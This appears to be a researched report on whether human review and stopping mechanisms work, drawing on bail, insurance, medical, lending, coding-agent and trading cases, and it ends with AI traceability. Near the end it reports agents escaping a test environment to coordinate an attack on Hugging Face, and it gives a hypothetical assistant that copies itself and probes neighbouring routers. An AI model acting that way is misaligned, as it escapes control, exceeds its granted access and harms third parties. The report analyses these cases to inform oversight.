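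In the dermatology study, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors gave the right answer in 31 of those 92, but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. At those rates, according to the break-even formula for human review, doctors would improve on CORA only if it were wrong more than about 24% of the time, and it was wrong 12.5% of the time. The doctors alone were wrong 29.2% of the time, so they still gained a lot from the advice. The relative accuracy of the person and the AI would also explain why, on rare blood diseases, language models help novices but not specialists.

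It does not explain why people followed wrong advice on mammograms and neglected useful advice on chest X-rays and loan applicants. Those differences probably have more to do with the setting. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The Commission's professionals got no feedback on whether the AI was right, and half of those with AI help had heard that the AI might make them discriminate.

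In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua argues from a formal model that people have less incentive to stay attentive as an AI improves, so people working with a very good system can do worse than people working with a mediocre one. If so, a bank that measures how well its officers catch errors this year cannot assume they will do as well after the next software update.

The experiments are especially uninformative about how well people catch rare errors. Researchers put mistakes into 30% of the later mammograms and half of the diagnostic cases, because with rarer mistakes they would have needed thousands of cases to measure how often people catch them. A doctor who sees three strange recommendations in an hour has a fair chance of becoming suspicious, while a loan officer whose software is wrong once in a hundred files may go all morning without seeing a mistake.

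## What records from real use show about human review

In records of live decisions, the consequences are real and the AI's errors are as rare as in ordinary work, but researchers usually don't know which decisions were right. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail or a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court or the applicant would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whose outcome anyone sees.

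### What a 99% approval rate can mean

Suppose reviewers at each of three offices check 10,000 AI outputs, approving 99% and overriding the other 100. The figures in the table are invented.

| Office | AI errors | Errors overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
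| Accurate AI, reviewers who override at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |

An inspector who saw only the approval rate could not tell these offices apart. Time logs would reveal approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the file, although a slow reviewer may still not be thinking. An office could also have reviewers decide some cases without seeing the AI's output, to find out how often they would have agreed with it anyway. It could plant errors in the output to see whether reviewers catch them, and have independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved and overridden cases. Few of the records below include even two of these measures.

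### Bail hearings in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a promise to return, called a signature bond, or must deposit cash. A score called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly chosen cases.

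| | Judge agreed with the recommendation | Judge was more lenient | Judge was harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see it (943 cases) | 69.9% | 20.7% | 9.4% |
| Saw it (948 cases) | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |

Seeing the formula's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge agreed with 70% of the recommendations without having seen them, so the agreement in the second row, about three cases in four, does not show that the judge deferred to the formula that often.

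To find out whether the recommendations improved decisions, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake: giving signature bonds to people who then misbehaved, and requiring cash from people who would have behaved without it. They could observe only the first kind.

Random assignment solves much of this problem. Let *m* be the share of all cases in which the judge gave a signature bond and the person misbehaved, *b* the share in which the judge demanded cash, and *r* the share who would misbehave if everybody got a signature bond. The cash bail group then includes *r* − *m* people who would have misbehaved, so the judge demanded cash unnecessarily from *b* − (*r* − *m*). Adding the two kinds of mistake gives:

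2*m* + *b* − *r*

Nobody knows *r*, but random assignment should make it the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers compare them. For example, if the judge demanded cash in 25% of cases in both groups, but *m* was 15% without the recommendations and 14% with them, the recommendations would have reduced the error rate by two percentage points.

In the actual data, the recommendations did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three risks. But the method requires that arrested people not know whether the judge saw the score, since knowing might change how they behave.

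Comparing the judge with the formula alone is harder, because the formula never decided a case by itself. If it recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, we don't know what would have happened with the signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the formula could have produced. Even with this uncertainty, the formula would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The recommendations of Llama 3, an open language model given the same information, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

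Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new violent crime, the analysis favours the judge if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit such a crime. For missed court dates, the unnecessary demand must be at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then misses court.

These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate the method. Decisions can also change for particular groups even when the overall effect is near zero. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women regardless of their risk, and stricter for men rated as risky.

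### Which judges improve on an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a large American city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

This study relied on cases reaching judges more or less by chance, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. It did not randomise who saw the algorithm's advice. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would detain, which shows how such people behave. The researchers extrapolated from these differences to defendants whom hardly any judge releases. Their conclusion therefore depends on the extrapolation being sound, though they offer evidence to support it.

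The results from the two places conflict less than they seem to. Dane County's formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25%. A cut-off that strict will lead to unnecessary bail even if the formula ranks defendants well by risk. Angelova and colleagues instead compared judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, a comparison that tests the ranking itself. Dane County might have got better results from its score by changing the cut-off.

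The finding about the 10% poses a problem for lawmakers, because a rule that lets every judge override allows far more bad overrides than good ones. A court could try to identify the judges whose overrides help, but tracking individual judges might weaken their independence.

Judges may also agree with an algorithm more often for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a second paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), examines judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A regulator would probably have been wrong to interpret the higher agreement as better use of the algorithm or as growing automation bias.

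A technical fault at an American child protection hotline created conditions closer to a test with planted errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the hotline's staff, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The researchers could compare these with the scores it should have shown, so they did not need to know what later happened to each child. Staff decisions generally moved closer to the tool's assessments after its introduction, but staff were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, evidently because they used other information about the case. This is some of the best evidence that human review can work outside a laboratory.

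### Kentucky's recommendations and Virginia's sentences

A recommendation can affect a judge even if it adds no information. Kentucky used a points system for defendants awaiting trial. From 2011 to 2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%.

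Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official system advised release. This differs from automation bias because the judge may follow the recommendation without believing it. Better training in the algorithm's weaknesses would therefore do little to change the judge's behavior.

Albright also found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. This gap does not by itself prove discrimination, because two people with the same score can have different case files. But a court that looks only at its overall override rate, without breaking it down by race, would not know there was a gap to investigate.

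Albright studied the judges' decisions, which courts record for everyone, so these results have no missing labels. But the decisions alone are not enough to judge whether the additional releases were wise.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores in sentencing. The study measured overall sentencing and reoffending, which avoided having to guess whether each sentence was correct. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the study found no detectable improvement in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

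Part of the reason was that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims other than preventing crime. For example, a judge might be lenient with a defendant for being young, even though young people reoffend more often. That override is a mistake if judged only by reoffending, but whether it is a legal mistake depends on the purpose of the sentence, which outcome data cannot determine. An earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

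### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case

Records of how long reviewers spend on each case are rare, but ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained some from the American insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

The software compares the treatment with the diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not normally cover. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took 10 seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that requiring review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

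Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company uses it after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. Most claims it checks are paid automatically, and its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. According to Cigna, most patients owe nothing extra after a denial because doctors in its network should not bill them. When ProPublica asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but declined to give details.

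Most of this reply concerns how much harm the denials did. It does not explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. Cigna set much longer targets for other work. Its dashboards from early 2022 allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, according to a ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, and some medical directors complained that even this was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours.

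If the documents are accurate, they are strong evidence of rubber-stamping but much weaker evidence that the denials were wrong, because a simple rule about codes may be right most of the time. At least one denial was wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in a Maryland man with bone pain. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test is how a deficiency would be documented. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

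Appeals are not enough to estimate how common such mistakes were. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. A congressional letter, reported by ProPublica, cited an overturn rate of about 80% for appealed denials, but that figure apparently did not come from the commercial plans that used PxDx. Estimating the error rate would require a full review of a random sample of denied claims.

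No court has decided whether Cigna broke the law. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action to go ahead but found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a denial of benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for treating the case as a class action on 29 October and that Cigna reply in January 2027.

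### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, America's largest private Medicare insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict. This program compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in its database and estimates how many more days of care the patient will need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

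News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces this number to the lawsuit, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 patients would have won. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, so the appeals alone are almost no evidence of the program's accuracy. They do suggest that patients with a good case often don't contest a denial.

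The allegation about staff targets is more informative about human review. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a STAT report that managers wanted clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. If that is true, close agreement between the staff and the program would be little evidence of independent review, because the company had made agreement part of the job. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, says that the tool only guides discussions about care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes Optum's spokesperson as saying that the lawsuit "has no merit".

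*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides some independent evidence on care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, and its denial rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold, according to an article reproduced by the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The company began using nH Predict in July 2019.

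The ninefold rise is the more relevant figure because the broader category also includes inpatient rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, for which UnitedHealth has told the court it does not use nH Predict. The timing does not prove that the program caused the rise, since the company could have changed its policies at the same time. The nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL reports in *ICYMI* that federal inspectors later found that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the program, denied 14% of the nursing home requests it handled, while insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%. The difference is modest, and the two groups of patients may have differed.

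In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left for later the question of whether nH Predict decides who gets coverage. Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, but those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survive because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A company that promises human review in a contract may therefore have to prove that it provided that review, even where no AI law applies.

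The order also gives the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they would need to tell real review from rubber-stamping. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how it designed and oversaw nH Predict, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care. It does not have to disclose the program's source code or data. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

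### Breast screening with fewer human readings

Cancer screening offers better data, because a missed tumour is usually found eventually. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial there randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to groups. In one group, AI first rated each scan for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans with lower ratings, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the AI's findings, but they still decided which women to call back.

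This arrangement found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading and cut the number of readings by 44%. Because the single reader could also have missed more cancers, the researchers counted those that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse.

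Having one radiologist instead of two read many of the scans therefore did no apparent harm. The trial does not show whether the remaining radiologist is needed, because no group had scans read only by the AI. How often radiologists agree with the AI would not show this either. More than 99% of women screened have no cancer, so even excellent radiologists will agree with a good program nearly all the time.

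### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Reviewers can correct an AI only if they keep the skills to do so. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors kept theirs at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared only colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after it became routine in their work.

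The researchers could not count the growths that doctors overlooked, so they used the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. That share fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. If the two groups of patients were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors were missing more of them.

That assumption is the study's main weakness, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and patients or workloads may have changed over the same months. The result still fits Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer practise. It also complicates the usual argument for a human backup, because doctors may have become worse at working alone by the time the software fails. Regular sessions without AI would let a hospital measure any decline and might help prevent one.

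### Loans with and without staff discretion

Lenders can eventually compare their decisions with repayments, but only for the loans they made. Random assignment again helps, because it gives people and software similar applicants to judge. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by staff and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but staff did worse on complicated ones, where lenders usually think human judgement is needed.

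*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) gives more support to discretion. In its field experiment with companies that sell to other businesses on credit, some of the companies could adjust an AI model's assessment of a customer. The researchers concluded that this discretion could improve on the model alone. A supplier that has dealt with a customer for years may know things that the model does not, while a loan officer who sees only the application form has less to add.

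Neither experiment tests the arrangement most relevant to Article 22 GDPR, in which an officer must sign each of the software's refusals. A bank could test it by lending to small random samples of two groups the software would refuse, applicants the officer would accept and applicants the officer would also refuse. Comparing their repayments would show whether the officer's overrides identify better borrowers, which the bank cannot learn even from years of approval statistics. The bank would lose money on some of these loans.

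### How people supervise AI agents

The largest records of people supervising AI agents come from software development. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Many of the requested actions were presumably harmless, so users could have reached that rate either by reviewing carefully or by clicking "yes" out of habit.

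Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

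This could be a sensible use of their attention. A user who has seen hundreds of sessions may know which mistakes to look for, and a person who approves 93 of 100 requests is probably not reading all of them closely. But the higher interruption rate may just mean that experienced users give the agent harder work, or that problems they once stopped at the permission stage now appear later. Users also choose when to give the agent more freedom, so those with hundreds of sessions may always have been more trusting than people who gave up after ten.

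Applying these figures to banks, hospitals or courts would be risky. Nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured was software engineering, where a programmer can often test the result and undo a bad change. A patient cannot undo taking a wrongly renewed medicine. The figures also do not show whether users interrupted the right actions. A company could test this by occasionally planting a harmful but safely contained request among the real ones.

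## Trading failures that moved faster than the people in charge

Trading firms have long used software that acts faster than anyone can follow, and financial regulators have investigated some of its worst failures almost minute by minute. Reports on three of these failures, from 2010, 2012 and 2022, show what people could see at the time and what stopped the software. The programs followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, but the people running them faced the same problem as people overseeing AI agents, which is how to stop a system that has already acted thousands of times.

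### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2014) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

A mutual fund group decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The group used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

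| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling in an already volatile market |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price falls 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are below 1% of their level at the start of the day; the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| Until 3:00 | Some individual shares keep falling, and a few trade at absurd prices |
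| 3:08 | The futures and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program was set to sell 9% of the trading volume, but volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the program could sell nearly eight times as fast even as the waiting buy orders almost disappeared.

Nothing had malfunctioned. A person could have halted the program during those 13 minutes, but the more important human decision came earlier, when somebody left price out of its instructions. With a minimum price, it would have stopped selling and waited. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could.

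Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything. Kirilenko and colleagues favour such pauses because they stop fast traders from getting ahead of everyone else and allow an orderly reopening that brings buyers and sellers back together. A single recovery after one pause is weak evidence for this. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) studied the pauses that American stock exchanges introduced after the crash and found that they tended to break price trends and helped traders work out what a share was worth, but did not calm the market.

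A pause on one exchange can also send sell orders to others. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several falling shares, but orders moved to other venues that may have had fewer buyers, according to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54 p.m., more than two minutes after the futures had started to recover. Nasdaq said it would cancel all trades more than 60% away from the market price.

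### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code for this program on eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

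The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function on that server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

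| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends staff the first of 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled"; nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders continuously; senior staff see large positions building up |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Staff look for the cause while the program keeps trading; they remove the new code from the seven working servers, which makes the problem worse |
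| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The emails gave Knight 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read them. The main monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, so the person watching had to know each limit by heart. It raised no automatic alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

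Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost roughly $50 million if staff had stopped the program after five minutes. Knight had already put a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Those positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the program within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

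The account also held positions from other sources, so such a tight limit might have interrupted normal business. But even a $200 million limit would have stopped the program after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million. These figures assume a steady pace and ignore orders already on their way to the exchange. They may still overstate the loss, because a smaller position is easier to sell without moving the price.

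Knight's staff spent much of the 45 minutes trying to diagnose the fault while the program was still connected to the market. The SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, a technician takes a large personal risk by disconnecting a program that handles about 1% or more of American share trading, but appears to be doing the job by continuing to look for the bug.

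Rule 15c3-5, the American rule requiring automatic checks before orders reach the market, was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. The chief executive had signed the annual certification, though because of a drafting error it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He had therefore accepted responsibility for controls that did not work. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data, but it fixed only the system involved. It paid $12 million over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

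### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Citigroup's software followed that instruction and, at about $7,684 a unit, the order came to $444 billion.

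A second fault hid the first. The trader checked a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total.

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:54 a.m. | The trader enters the order |
| 8:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling; the trader overrides all those that can be overridden |
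| 8:56 | A final box shows a total of about $196 billion; the trader clicks "OK" |
| 8:56:40 | The trading algorithm starts work, and 284 alerts about very large orders appear within six seconds; the team on duty does not escalate them |
| 9:07 | The trader notices that the desk's position is wrong and growing |
| 9:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 9:31 | Another monitoring team emails the team on duty |

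The trader was a human in the loop, and the order could not proceed without those two clicks. Reading all 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, mixed in with hundreds that the trader could dismiss together. The warning about the order's total value could not show the value because the price was missing. The number of warnings does not explain why the trader accepted the final box, which displayed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

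The automatic controls worked better. Hard blocks on individual shares stopped $248 billion of the order, and missing data and closed markets removed another $7 billion. Once trading started, the software suspended orders worth $163 billion. The algorithm also spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the rest. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

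A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had never introduced it in London. That limit was almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would not have interfered with ordinary business. A limit evidently doesn't have to be precise to be useful, but somebody has to maintain it. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup had loosened another control by raising the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the incident.

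The people employed to watch the trading did little to catch the mistake. The usual monitoring desk was unstaffed because of planned leave. Its replacements phoned other desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling, but did not connect the fall to their own firm's alerts. The second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. Hundreds of warnings about the original entry had not exposed the mistake. The trader who made it found it by looking at a separate risk system, which showed a large negative position where there should have been a positive one.

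The FCA and PRA fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, Citigroup lost $2.7 million after monitoring staff overlooked an exchange's rejection of a sell order. Staff worked through alerts in sequence, and their screen did not rank them by size or urgency.

### How the ways of stopping compare

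| Mechanism | Speed | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a person can dismiss | As fast as the person reads and understands it | People learn to click through, and the firm believes somebody has checked |
| Hard block | Before the order leaves the firm | It rejects legitimate orders, or lets through an unbalanced part of a larger one |
| Kill switch | Quick to work, but only after somebody notices and decides | Customers' orders go unfilled, and the firm keeps the positions it has already taken |
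| Exchange or market-wide halt | Immediate if software triggers it | Nobody can trade, and orders may move to venues that are still open |

Hard blocks have the best record in these cases, but they can have side effects. At Citigroup they removed 58 of the 349 stocks in the order. Even if the amounts had been right, the remaining stocks would no longer have matched the risk the trader was trying to offset. Blocking the whole order is usually safer, although the risk then isn't offset until somebody enters the order again.

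Even a kill switch that cancels orders instantly depends on someone deciding to use it. The Citigroup trader took three and a half minutes to cancel the order after seeing the wrong position, about a quarter of the time it was trading. Knight's senior staff saw a problem when the market opened and needed about 45 minutes to stop it. A firm could shorten this delay by requiring staff to disconnect a system before diagnosing it. In trading, an unnecessary disconnection usually costs much less than waiting.

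In the flash crash, separate programs reacting to each other caused most of the damage, and the exchange's automatic pause was the only control that acted on all of them. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes the exchange's current version of the pause, which takes a contract out of normal trading when its price moves too far too quickly.

Officials at the Bank of England expect AI agents to make this problem worse. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sarah Breeden's concern that agents could amplify price swings if they react in unison. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that agents might also collude or threaten the supply of willing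 buyers and sellers. Both were describing risks rather than past incidents, but the flash crash makes Breeden's concern plausible because simpler programs produced a similar result while following their instructions.

### From trading to hospitals and courts

Regulators investigate failures, so their reports don't show how often the same controls succeed. Citigroup's New York limit may have stopped dozens of mistyped orders since 2013, or none, and neither would have led to a fine. Nor would a trader reading a warning and correcting the order. Dismissible warnings may therefore work better than the Citigroup case suggests. Regulators could find out by collecting firms' records of blocked orders and overridden warnings, including what traders did next.

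The reports may also make the missing control look more obvious than it was beforehand. Both firms settled, Knight without admitting most of the findings and Citigroup with a 30% discount on its fines, so no court tested either regulator's explanation. The sequence of events is probably reliable because it comes largely from system records, but claiming that a particular procedure would have prevented the failure requires more judgement.

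Medicine and the courts lack some of what made it possible to contain these failures. Knight's mistake appeared on a screen, though a bad one, as a rapidly growing position. If screening software misses early eye disease, nobody sees a number rise. An insurer could have its software suspended automatically when the share of refusals suddenly doubles. That would catch a fault like Knight's, but not software that has wrongly refused the same kind of patient since its first day.

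A judge who receives a wrong risk score at a bail hearing is in much the same position as the trader who saw −58,000,000, because both numbers look plausible. Another system soon contradicted the trader's number, but if the judge detains the defendant, there may never be evidence that the score was wrong.

Stopping an automated system is also less safe outside trading, since a hospital that switches off the software sorting its emergency patients needs staff ready to take over at once. A court cannot undo the months someone has spent in jail the way an exchange can cancel a trade made at one cent.

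## How each AI action could be traced to a person

Investigators could reconstruct the failures at Knight and Citigroup because each order came from a known firm whose systems had recorded it. EU rules require trading firms to be able to trace every order, but no comparable rule covers most AI agents outside trading.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. OpenAI could answer for all of them as a company, but finding out which agent took a particular step, and why, is much harder.

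### Thin identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin" identity for a link between every action an AI takes and a human principal. They compare it to banks' "know your customer" checks. A bank establishes who a customer is when it opens the account, so that investigators can later connect a suspicious payment to a real person. A scheme for AI agents could likewise check the principal once and attach a credential to everything the agent does afterwards.

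One example shows why a name in a log is not enough to trace an AI's action to a person. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist. The log shows that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, and nobody admits to running it.

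Unlike a bank's customer, an AI agent can make copies of itself, which limits the comparison. Arbel and colleagues add that even people who mean no harm have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, because they are unlikely to be sued over an agent that nobody can connect to them.

### What a complete record needs

A duty to trace every AI action requires a definition of an action. An agent that buys a fridge may perform hundreds of calculations, open 60 web pages and send one payment. Logging every calculation would make the payment hard to find, but logging only "bought a fridge" would omit that the agent gave the customer's address to five shops. A workable definition is probably anything the agent does that changes something outside its own workspace or passes information out of it. The definition also has to include some decisions to do nothing, such as when screening software harms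 a patient who has eye disease by clearing them instead of referring them.

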